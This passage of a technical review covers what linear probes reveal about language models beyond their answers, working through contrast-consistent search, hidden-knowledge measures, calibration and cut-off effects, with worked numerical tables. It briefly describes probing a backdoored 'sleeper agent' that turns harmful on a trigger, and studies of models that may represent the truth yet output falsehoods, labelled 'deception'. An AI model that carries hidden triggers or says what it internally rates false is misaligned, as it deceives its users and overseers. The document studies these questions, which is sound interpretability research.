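# Gaps between what language models represent internally and what they say

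## Probes, token probabilities and verbal reports

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. In doing so, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict facts about a text from the activations it causes, and these predictions do not always match the model's answers. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a language model asked whether Sting is a police officer gave high probability to the wrong answer, yes, while a probe on its activations picked no. Activations might be a better guide to a model than its own words, or they might only be a different guide with its own faults.

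The disagreements concern truth (whether a statement is true, whatever the model says about it), confidence (how likely the model's answer is to be right) and intention (what the output is meant to achieve, such as deceiving a user). Labels for truth come from reference works, and those for confidence from marking the model's answers. Intention is harder to label because nobody can look up a model's aims, so researchers often give the model a known aim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, describes probes on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, switches on harmful behaviour.

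### From activations to output scores

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that Gaperon, a model of standard design, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

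Every layer does two things to the vector at each token. Its attention step mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and its feed-forward step (also called the MLP) transforms the result at each token separately. Both steps add to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, leaving out some rescaling,

h_l = h_(l−1) + Attn_l(h_(l−1)) + MLP_l(h′_l)

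where h_l is the vector after layer l and h′_l is the vector after that layer's attention step. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because the layers only ever add, something that an early layer wrote into the vector can still be there at the end, unless a later layer happens to cancel it. That holds whether or not anything downstream needs it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The program picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats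 the process. The model uses the last token's vector because attention runs only backwards, so no other vector can contain information from the whole text.

### How researchers train and test a probe

Say that researchers want to find out from the activations whether a statement is true. They gather statements with known truth values, run the model on each, and save the vector h at one layer and one token, often the last. The usual probe is a short formula:

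p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a single number that shifts the total. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z into the range from 0 to 1, so p can be read as the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones, and leaves the language model unchanged. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a vector lies. Some researchers skip the fitting and set w to the average vector for one class minus the average vector for the other.

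A good fit on the training statements proves very little. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable values, enough to fit any labelling of 4,097 statements, even a random one (barring exact coincidences among the vectors). The score that matters is therefore the one on held-out data, meaning statements not used in training. It also matters which data researchers hold out. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, used logic problems built on 30 proof structures. They trained each probe on 29 structures and tested it on the one left out, so that a probe could not score by recognising a structure from its training data.

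### Four levels at which to read a model

Researchers can look for a model's answer to a yes/no question in four places. The earliest is the activations, which they read with a probe. Next is the answer margin, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. A forced choice keeps only the sign of the margin, giving YES if it is positive and NO if it is negative. Free text is whatever the model writes without restrictions, and it may contain neither word.

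The margin is a linear readout, like a probe's w·h. Each logit is the dot product of the final vector h and one row of the unembedding, so the margin equals u·h, where u is the YES row minus the NO row. But u comes from training the model to predict tokens in text, whereas researchers fit w to labelled examples of the specific property they want to detect.

When the answer is a single word, each level is a function of the one before it. Information about whether the statement is true can be lost along the way, but, as Villuri and colleagues note, it cannot be added. A particular probe may still do worse than the margin if it has too little data or reads an unhelpful layer. The rule no longer holds when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because each new token sets off another pass through the network, and the text can contain results that were not in any activation when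 the question ended.

A claimed gap always compares two of these levels, and the claim depends on which two. "The model knows more than it says" may mean that a probe is more accurate than free text, or that it is more accurate than the margin. The second claim is much stronger, because anyone with access to the logits can compute a margin without training anything.

The comparison can also be unfair to the model because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a probe trains on many labelled examples while the model answers with none. When they fine-tuned the language model GPT2-XL on true question-answer pairs, querying the tuned model beat probing the original by 6.9 percentage points on science exam questions and by 4.0 points on a set of factual claims. On a third set, yes/no questions taken from search queries, the probe was still 1.7 points ahead. Some of what looks like hidden knowledge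 may therefore come from the probe's training on the task.

### A worked example with six statements

Suppose a model judges three true and three false statements and answers YES to all six. The third column of the table gives the sigmoid of the margin, which is the probability of YES if YES and NO are the only permitted answers.

| Statement | Margin (YES minus NO) | Probability of YES | Answer with cut-off at 0 | Answer with cut-off at 2.0 |
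|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 3.1 | 0.96 | YES | YES |
| B (true) | 2.9 | 0.95 | YES | YES |
| C (true) | 2.6 | 0.93 | YES | YES |
| D (false) | 2.7 | 0.94 | YES | YES |
| E (false) | 1.2 | 0.77 | YES | NO |
| F (false) | 0.8 | 0.69 | YES | NO |

Three of the six answers are correct, the same as chance. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on true statements (100%) and on false ones (0%), is also 50%. The two figures match here only because half the statements are true. With 90 true statements and 10 false ones, a model that always answers YES would have 90% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

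The margins still mostly rank the true statements above the false ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Three true and three false statements make nine true-false pairs. A and B each outscore all three false statements, while C outscores E and F but not D. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it can be high even when every answer is YES.

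Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.0 changes the answers for E and F to NO and gives five right out of six. Any cut-off between 1.2 and 2.6 does the same. None gets all six right, because C scores below D. Villuri and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small model. The result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The cut-off was chosen using the same statements it then sorted, whereas a proper test would set it on other data. And with only six statements, chance alone would produce an AUROC at least as high as the 8/9 seen here one time in ten, since two of the 20 ways to label three statements as true do so.

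A model can rank statements well and still be badly calibrated, so the two need to be measured separately. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. In the example, the average probability of YES is 0.87, but only half the statements are true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by probability and averages the gap between each group's mean probability and actual frequency, weighted by group size. For these six statements it is about 0.37, which is very poor. Subtracting 2.0 from every margin lowers the average probability to 0.55 but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

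### What a successful probe leaves open

Testing a probe on held-out data rules out the crudest kind of memorising, but it does not show that the probe's score depends on what the model has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe reflects what the activations encode or has learned the task from its own training labels. They trained probes on ELMo, an earlier, non-transformer language model, to tag each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these random tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them word by word.

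A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra hidden layer, which can draw curved boundaries, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the linear probe's result is much more trustworthy. Results like this are one reason many researchers prefer linear probes, though even the linear probe predicted most of the control task's random tags correctly.

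Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, accept that probes need baselines but object to this control. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the task may be easy and nothing like language. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that random tags suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to build an equivalent for properties of whole sentences. This difficulty applies to probes for truth, which is a property of whole sentences.

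*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to probes that predict which activations from a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, will succeed when copied into another run. An activation's position in the chain partly predicts success, so one set of control probes is trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC exceeded that of these controls by 0.28 in one open model and 0.26 in another.

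Even a probe that passes such a control shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. Belinkov's 2022 survey in *Computational Linguistics* is the standard statement of this caution. Researchers freeze the trained model before training the probe, so the procedure does not test whether the model uses that information to produce its output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a certain property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

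Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) give a more recent example in *What do your logits know?*, using models that take images as well as text. They showed the models pictures of three to ten geometric objects and asked whether a particular object was present. A linear probe on the activations of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, could estimate the number of other objects with an average error of 0.60, compared with a baseline error of 2.00. When the estimate used only the logits for "yes" and "no", the error was 1.78. The activations held a fairly good count of the background objects, which the question didn't require, and almost none of that information reached the answer.

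A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the property. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Similarly, a truth probe might track how familiar a statement is, if the true statements in its training data are also the familiar ones. A linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent either, since the activations may encode it nonlinearly. To show that a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

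Researchers who accept all this still disagree about what the gaps are. Some think models hold knowledge they do not express, which a good internal readout can recover. Others think the information is lost only when the scores are turned into an answer, as happens with the six statements. The most sceptical think probes detect whatever happened to correlate with truth, confidence or intention in their training data, rather than belief.

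## The case that models know things they do not say

The first of these views takes the word "know" fairly literally. It holds that a model that gives a wrong answer may still distinguish right answers from wrong ones internally, and that its training or the way it generates text keeps it from giving the right one.

Even before any experiments, there were reasons to expect language models to know things they do not say. Language models learn to imitate human text, and some of that text is false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained this way may repeat common misconceptions, and that training a model to please human raters may teach it errors the raters can't detect. In both cases, representing what is true would still help the model. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an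 LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give an example. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to add that this is an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that predicts both continuations well has to distinguish the two sentences, so its activations should differ between them.

Azaria and Mitchell also give three reasons why the same model might write a false sentence. First, it generates one token at a time and can't go back. Suppose it has written that Tiztoutine is a town in Africa "located in the republic of". Each word was a plausible choice, but Tiztoutine is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so no correct ending is left and the model writes "Niger". Second, a true statement may have many possible wordings that split the probability, so a single false wording can be the most likely one. Third, random sampling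 may pick a token that makes the sentence false. All three can happen even when the model knows the fact.

### Finding a truth direction without labels

Burns and colleagues looked for this internal distinction by training a probe without labels for which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Few other features have this property.

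For each yes/no question, the method writes out one version that ends in "Yes" (x⁺) and one that ends in "No" (x⁻), and saves the activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word itself. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, and training makes the sum of two terms as small as possible:

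consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also meet this condition, so the confidence term rules it out by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Labelling both versions false would satisfy the confidence term, but the consistency term penalises that.

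Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.3 to the "No" version. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 and the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.13. The total would be 0.25 if the probe gave 0.5 to both versions, and 1 if it gave 0 to both. It is zero only when the probe gives 1 to one version and 0 to the other. The method answers the question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which here gives 0.8, or yes.

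The two terms don't determine which end of the direction stands for truth. A probe with every answer reversed would do just as well. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the labels and reported the better one, so they did use labels for this one choice.

They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and choosing the ending of a story. One of the models had trained on most of the datasets, so they left it out of the averages. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the models' own answers. About half of that lead disappeared when they moved each model's cut-off so that it gave both answers equally often, which raised the average accuracy of the models' own answers to 67.2%. The remaining four-point lead varied by model. CCS did 12.7 points better than the corrected answers on T5,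 but 2.2 points worse on RoBERTa. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS found only part of the information that a probe could extract.

A second experiment bears more directly on the gap between knowing and saying. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. Most models ignored them, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model built for question answering, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. That CCS probe used UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the text. On the activations of the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, a drop similar to that in the model's answers. The model seems to represent the right answer while reading and lose it while writing. However, Burns and colleagues add in a footnote that a prefix of correctly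 answered questions had a similar effect. The prefix may therefore have lowered accuracy simply because it was unfamiliar, rather than because the model imitated errors despite representing the right answers.

CCS directions also carried over between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews, where the answers were "positive" and "negative", averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. That counts against the idea that each probe had only learned which label was more common in its own data. The direction may still not represent knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent difference left after the subtraction may be something else. Burns and colleagues didn't test the method on models that lie, and they say it can work only if the model actively evaluates whether its input is true.

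### Probes trained on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell used labels, a more direct approach. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and companies. They made most of the false statements by swapping in a value from another row of the same table, turning "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" into "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained their probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

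The probe labelled an average of 71% of statements correctly using activations from OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Facebook, and 83% using activations from Llama 2 7B. The best layer for both models was in the middle of the network or a little after it. When Azaria and Mitchell showed OPT-6.7b a few labelled examples and asked it to label a statement itself, it got about 54% right. A misplaced cut-off between "true" and "false" answers is unlikely to explain much of this difference, because they had already adjusted for the model's tendency to answer "true". But OPT-6.7b had no training in following instructions, and its poor answers may partly reflect trouble with the task format. The same kind of probe also got only 54% right using activations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which suggests the probe wasn't simply picking up on wording that any language model would register.

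The case for hidden knowledge depends on the probe working on statements the model writes itself, and the results there were weaker than on statements the researchers gave it. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write sentences and kept 245 that people could check. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%. Raising its cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%, so the probe had a calibration problem much like the one language models have.

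Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated both experiments and got nearly the same numbers, but they doubted that the statements were a fair test. Random swaps produce sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a probe could reject because a model would hardly ever write them. The dataset also includes obscure facts that the model may not have learned. Servedio and colleagues therefore built a harder set, in which the false statements were plausible to the model, and dropped facts whose true version it gave a low probability. They built another set from the model's own answers to questions. They conclude that the earlier findings hold in part, but that getting probes to generalise to text written by the model "remains challenging". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe design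 on altered statements, is more critical and attributes the probes' success to superficial resemblance.

### Right answers among the wrong ones

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four open models answer questions freely, marked each answer as right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the mark. Their main finding was that the signal of correctness is strongest at the part of the reply that makes it right or wrong, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Earlier probes usually read the last token of the answer or of the question.

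The table gives AUROCs for three of the paper's ten datasets: trivia questions, sentences in which the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to, and maths problems. The first row shows the best of six scores based on the model's outputs, such as the lowest logit in the answer or the probability that the model labels its answer true.

| | Mistral 7B: trivia | Mistral 7B: pronouns | Mistral 7B: maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Llama 3 8B: pronouns | Llama 3 8B: maths |
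|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best output-based score | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Reading the right token helps in every case, but the probe's lead over the outputs ranges from 0.04 for Llama on trivia to 0.33 for Mistral on pronouns.

A good AUROC here doesn't yet show that the model knows the right answer. Some questions are harder than others, and a probe could predict which answers are probably wrong by detecting which questions are hard for the model. A probe at the end of the trivia question, before Mistral had written anything, already reached an AUROC of 0.76.

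Orgad and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same question. They drew 30 answers to each question and picked the one the probe scored highest. This beat the model's usual answer on all three tasks. The gain was very small on questions that the model mostly got right anyway. It reached 30 to 40 points in some of the groups where the model had no preference for the right answer, such as questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once in 30 tries. The model usually fails on those groups by definition, so almost any other way of choosing has room to improve. Even so, the probe had to pick out the right answer from many wrong ones, which it couldn't have done by measuring only the difficulty of the question.

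Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat predictions based on the model's logits. The exceptions were mainly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several task-specific notions of truth instead of a universal one. If so, researchers can't assume that a truth probe trained on one subject will show what a model knows about another.

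### A definition of hidden knowledge

All this work left open what it means for a model to know something. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give a definition that applies in the same way to a model's outputs and to its activations. It starts from a question, a set of plausible answers and a scoring function, which is any procedure that uses the model to give each answer a number. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and count how often the correct one scores higher:

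K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct-incorrect pairs)

The full definition averages this over different wordings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the scoring function gets every pair right and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, someone asks a model who wrote a certain novel. The author is Anna Berg, and "A. Berg" also counts as correct. Pairing each of these two answers with each of three wrong names gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The first score in the table, P(a|q), is the probability that the model generates the answer when asked the question. The second, P(True), is the probability that the model answers "correct" when given the question and the answer and asked whether the answer is right.

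| Answer | P(a\|q) | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg (correct) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| A. Berg (correct) | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Ingrid Holm | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Peter Lund | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Karin Dahl | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **K** | **2/6 = 0.33** | **5/6 = 0.83** | **6/6 = 1** |

Under P(a|q), "Anna Berg" scores higher than two of the wrong names and "A. Berg" scores higher than none. Under P(True), the only mistake is that "Ingrid Holm" scores higher than "A. Berg". The probe ranks every pair correctly, so K* is 1 for the probe and 0 for the other two.

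K resembles AUROC, but it only compares answers to the same question, so a probe can't score higher by detecting that one question is harder than another. Like AUROC, K doesn't depend on a cut-off. A badly placed cut-off, which explains many gaps according to the second view, therefore can't explain a gap in K.

Gekhman and colleagues call a scoring function external if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it can also use intermediate results such as activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function has a higher average K on them than every external function, by a margin large enough to rule out chance. In the example, the probe's K is three times that of P(a|q) but only 20% above that of P(True). The definition uses the 20% gap because the internal function must beat every external one.

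Nobody can test a probe against every external function, so experiments can only show that it beats the external scores researchers have thought to test. Requiring a probe to beat every external function is also stricter than it may seem. The list of logits for the whole vocabulary is usually far longer than the activation vector it is computed from, and a function trained on the whole list could, in principle, recover most of what a probe reads from the last layer.

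### A test on 1,700 questions

Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores: P(a|q), a version of it adjusted for answer length, and P(True). They tested them on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions per model. The questions were of four kinds: whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They chose these kinds because each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. A capital city would be easier to guess because there are only about 200.

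For each question, the researchers generated one answer by choosing the model's most likely token at each step, then sampled 1,000 more according to the model's own probabilities. For the 64% of questions where the reference answer wasn't among these, they added it by hand. Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference. The researchers checked 1,080 of these labels and estimated that 91% to 100% of the answers marked correct were correct, depending on the type of question.

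Their internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations as it processed the question and an answer. A probe trained on whatever answers a model happens to give may learn only to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, because most of the right answers come from questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 separate questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong answer from the same model to the same question.

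The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average relative lead over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external score was always P(True), which means the models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Asking a model to check an answer therefore reveals some of the knowledge it seems not to express, and in Llama's case most of it.

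One of the paper's real examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. With two correct answers and four incorrect ones, K was 3/8 for P(a|q), 5/8 for P(True) and 8/8 for the probe. The probe scored the two correct answers at only 0.465 and 0.080, so the usual cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. The probe ranked the answers correctly, but its scores didn't show anything like a firm belief that Volvo makes the bus.

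Gemma never answered "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, and the study found other cases like this. For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the reference answer, the probe ranked it above every incorrect one in 9% of all questions. The figure is 7.2% under a stricter count that also requires the model to give the reference answer a probability below 0.01. The model hardly ever gives these answers, since an answer with even a 0.3% chance per attempt would be missing from 1,000 attempts only about one time in 20.

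The probe can't have produced the 9% just by detecting how likely an answer is, because it would then have put a never-sampled answer near the bottom. Its training pairs could have taught it to track likelihood, since the right answer was the model's top choice and the wrong one came from a setting that makes unlikely words more common. A stronger objection is that the reference answer is the only candidate in these questions that the model didn't write, and the probe might react to that. A useful control would be to add wrong answers from the same source as the reference answers, such as the spouses of other people in the dataset, and see how often the probe ranks those first.

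Hidden knowledge should also have a practical use, because a probe that recognises right answers can help select them. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the answer with the highest P(a|q) already gave 22.3%. The probe's accuracy reached 32.0% when the reference answer was always among the candidates, so the bigger obstacle was that the models often did not generate the right answer in any sample.

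The probe also missed many correct answers. At least one sampled answer was correct in 44.3% of questions, and the probe picked a correct one in little more than half of those. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed some of these answers, which would leave no knowledge for the probe to find. The models with the most hidden knowledge also didn't gain the most. Gemma had the largest gap in K but improved by only one percentage point, while Llama had the smallest gap and improved by 3.3. K counts every correctly ordered pair of answers, whereas choosing an answer depends only on which one ranks first, so a large gap in K doesn't mean that a model could answer many more questions.

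### Limits of the result and later tests

Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Sampling and labelling 1,000 answers per question takes a lot of resources, so they used no model above 9 billion parameters, and the study doesn't show whether the gap grows or shrinks with model size. For the same reason, they used one wording per question, although their definition averages over many. They also didn't check related facts. A model that ranks Paris first as the capital of France might not rank "Paris is in France" above its alternatives, and it would be odd to say that such a model knows the capital. A single mislabelled answer can also flip K* from 0 to 1, and the 9% figure depends on K*. However, they tried only one kind of internal score, and a better one could widen the gap.

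If a model has knowledge of its own, its activations should predict whether its answers are right better than another model's activations do. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so a probe on a second model can do well just by detecting how hard a question is. To remove this advantage, the study looked at questions on which the models disagreed. On factual questions, a model's own activations then gave an advantage of about 5% for all the models tested. In mathematical reasoning there was no advantage. The results support the idea for facts, which is where Gekhman and colleagues tested it, but the effect is modest. They also suggest that in mathematics, probes mostly detect something about the problem that is also reflected in other models' activations.

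How much a probe can recover depends heavily on whether the questions resemble its training data. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a small classifier reads a model's activations and decides which answers can go out without human review. It ranked answers better than the model's own statements of confidence did. With a target of 95% accuracy, it could let through most answers on the datasets it had trained on, but only about a fifth on new ones. The stated confidence came from a 2-billion-parameter model, and a larger model might have judged its own answers better.

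*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) reports a much larger gap in the more recent Qwen3.5 models. Probes easily decoded the right answer in cases where the usual scoring of outputs failed completely. The paper attributes the failure to a late stage, when the model turns its internal representation into scores for particular words.

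## The case that the information is lost only when the answer is chosen

On the second view, activations can separate true from false where a model's answers do not, but the information is lost only when the answer is chosen. The output scores (logits) already favour the right answers, and a badly placed cut-off or an awkward answer format hides this. If so, anyone who can see the logits can recover much of what probes seem to uncover.

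### Confident models and unsure probes

Liu and colleagues asked whether a model is doing something like lying when it answers a question wrongly but a probe answers it correctly. They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and got an answer to each question in two ways. The first, querying, used the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers. The second used a linear probe on the activations of the last layer. They then looked at how confident each method was when the two disagreed, and defined three classes of disagreement.

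In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe each do well on questions where the other does badly, and the probe scores higher overall if it does well on more questions. Only "deception" fits the idea that a model represents the truth but outputs something else. Liu and colleagues use that word only because earlier papers did, though, and they make no claim about intentions.

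"Deception" was uncommon. On the search-query questions (BoolQ) and the science exam questions (SciQ), the probe and the query rarely contradicted each other confidently, and the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. "Deception" took a notable share only on the factual claims (CREAK), where the probe also made many errors. The probe's largest lead was also on CREAK, where it scored 71.0% on GPT-J against the query's 50.4%. The models' own answers were barely better than chance there, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt might have changed the result.

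They attribute much of the probe's advantage to calibration. Suppose the right answer is "no", the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, and the probe gives "no" a probability of 0.55. The probe counts as right and the model as wrong, although the probe is close to guessing. GPT-J's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two datasets, while the probe's were well calibrated on all three.

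But overconfidence alone can't lower accuracy. Pulling every probability halfway towards 0.5 would make an overconfident model less confident without changing any of its answers. The answers change only if the cut-off moves or the questions' ranking by probability changes. Liu and colleagues did not separate these two possibilities.

They did show that the probe and the query draw on partly different information. They averaged the two probabilities, using weights chosen on 500 separate examples, and the combination beat the probe in four of six cases. The biggest gain was for GPT-J on SciQ, where the query scored 84.1%, the probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%. If the probe read the model's true opinion and the query gave only a corrupted copy of it, adding the query's probability to the probe's shouldn't help.

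In a talk about the work of Liu and colleagues, Stephen Casper, one of the group, attributed the difference in calibration to the labelled examples that only the probe had seen. In unpublished experiments he mentioned, the fine-tuned model also beat a probe trained for consistency, as in CCS, but that comparison favours the fine-tuned model because only it had labels. Fine-tuning also changes the model's weights, so its success doesn't prove that the original model could have given the same answers.

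### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues built a task that separates a bad cut-off from a bad ranking. They made 600 short logical arguments from 30 proof structures and 20 topics. In each trial, they showed a model the premises and one candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 trials used the true conclusion, and the other half used a copy with one edit that stopped it from following, usually a switch between a statement and its negation. Because the researchers made the errors themselves, they knew every right answer.

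Villuri and colleagues report that Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions in a balanced set of valid and invalid ones, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 false conclusions that they had generated with fixed rules. Yet its answer margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. A probe on the layer 18 activations reached 0.964. For comparison, a score based only on word overlap between the premises and the conclusion reached 0.759.

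Some of this signal has little to do with logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, because many of the edited sentences sound odd on their own. The premises mattered most when the edit swapped who did what, which left a normal sentence with the same words. On those trials the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the activations hold some information about whether the conclusion follows.

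The answers failed because of where the margins sat. Villuri and colleagues measure this with an offset:

offset = (mean of the margins) / (standard deviation of the margins)

For Qwen3-0.6B the offset was +4.6, so the average margin lay 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the cut-off in a forced choice. All 1,200 margins were positive. Valid conclusions mostly had higher margins than invalid ones, as in the example with six statements, but both kinds were far above zero, on the YES side.

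If that is the whole problem, moving the cut-off should solve it. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cut-off and, as with their probes, tested it only on proof structures left out of the fitting. The fitted cut-off, about 2.93, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Putting the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well without labelled examples, but it required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid, which someone checking real arguments wouldn't know.

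Showing the model four worked examples before each question had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.9%. The offset fell from +4.64 to +0.01, while the AUROC of the margin hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. These figures exclude the two structures that supplied the examples. The examples seem mostly to have moved the cut-off rather than taught the model how to do the task. They also changed the order of the trials somewhat, since the rank correlation between the margins with and without examples was 0.79.

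Qwen3-0.6B did better still when it could write out up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. It got 90.2% right, about nine points more than with the best cut-off and about the same as the probe's 89.8%. The extra computation that written reasoning allows probably explains this result, which a shifted cut-off can't account for.

### How far the offset explains behaviour

To check whether the result was specific to one small model and one prompt, Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families, varying the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a relevant meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the offset moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93). When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, even models that ranked the examples well had an accuracy of around 50%. The margin's AUROC varied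 much less than accuracy did.

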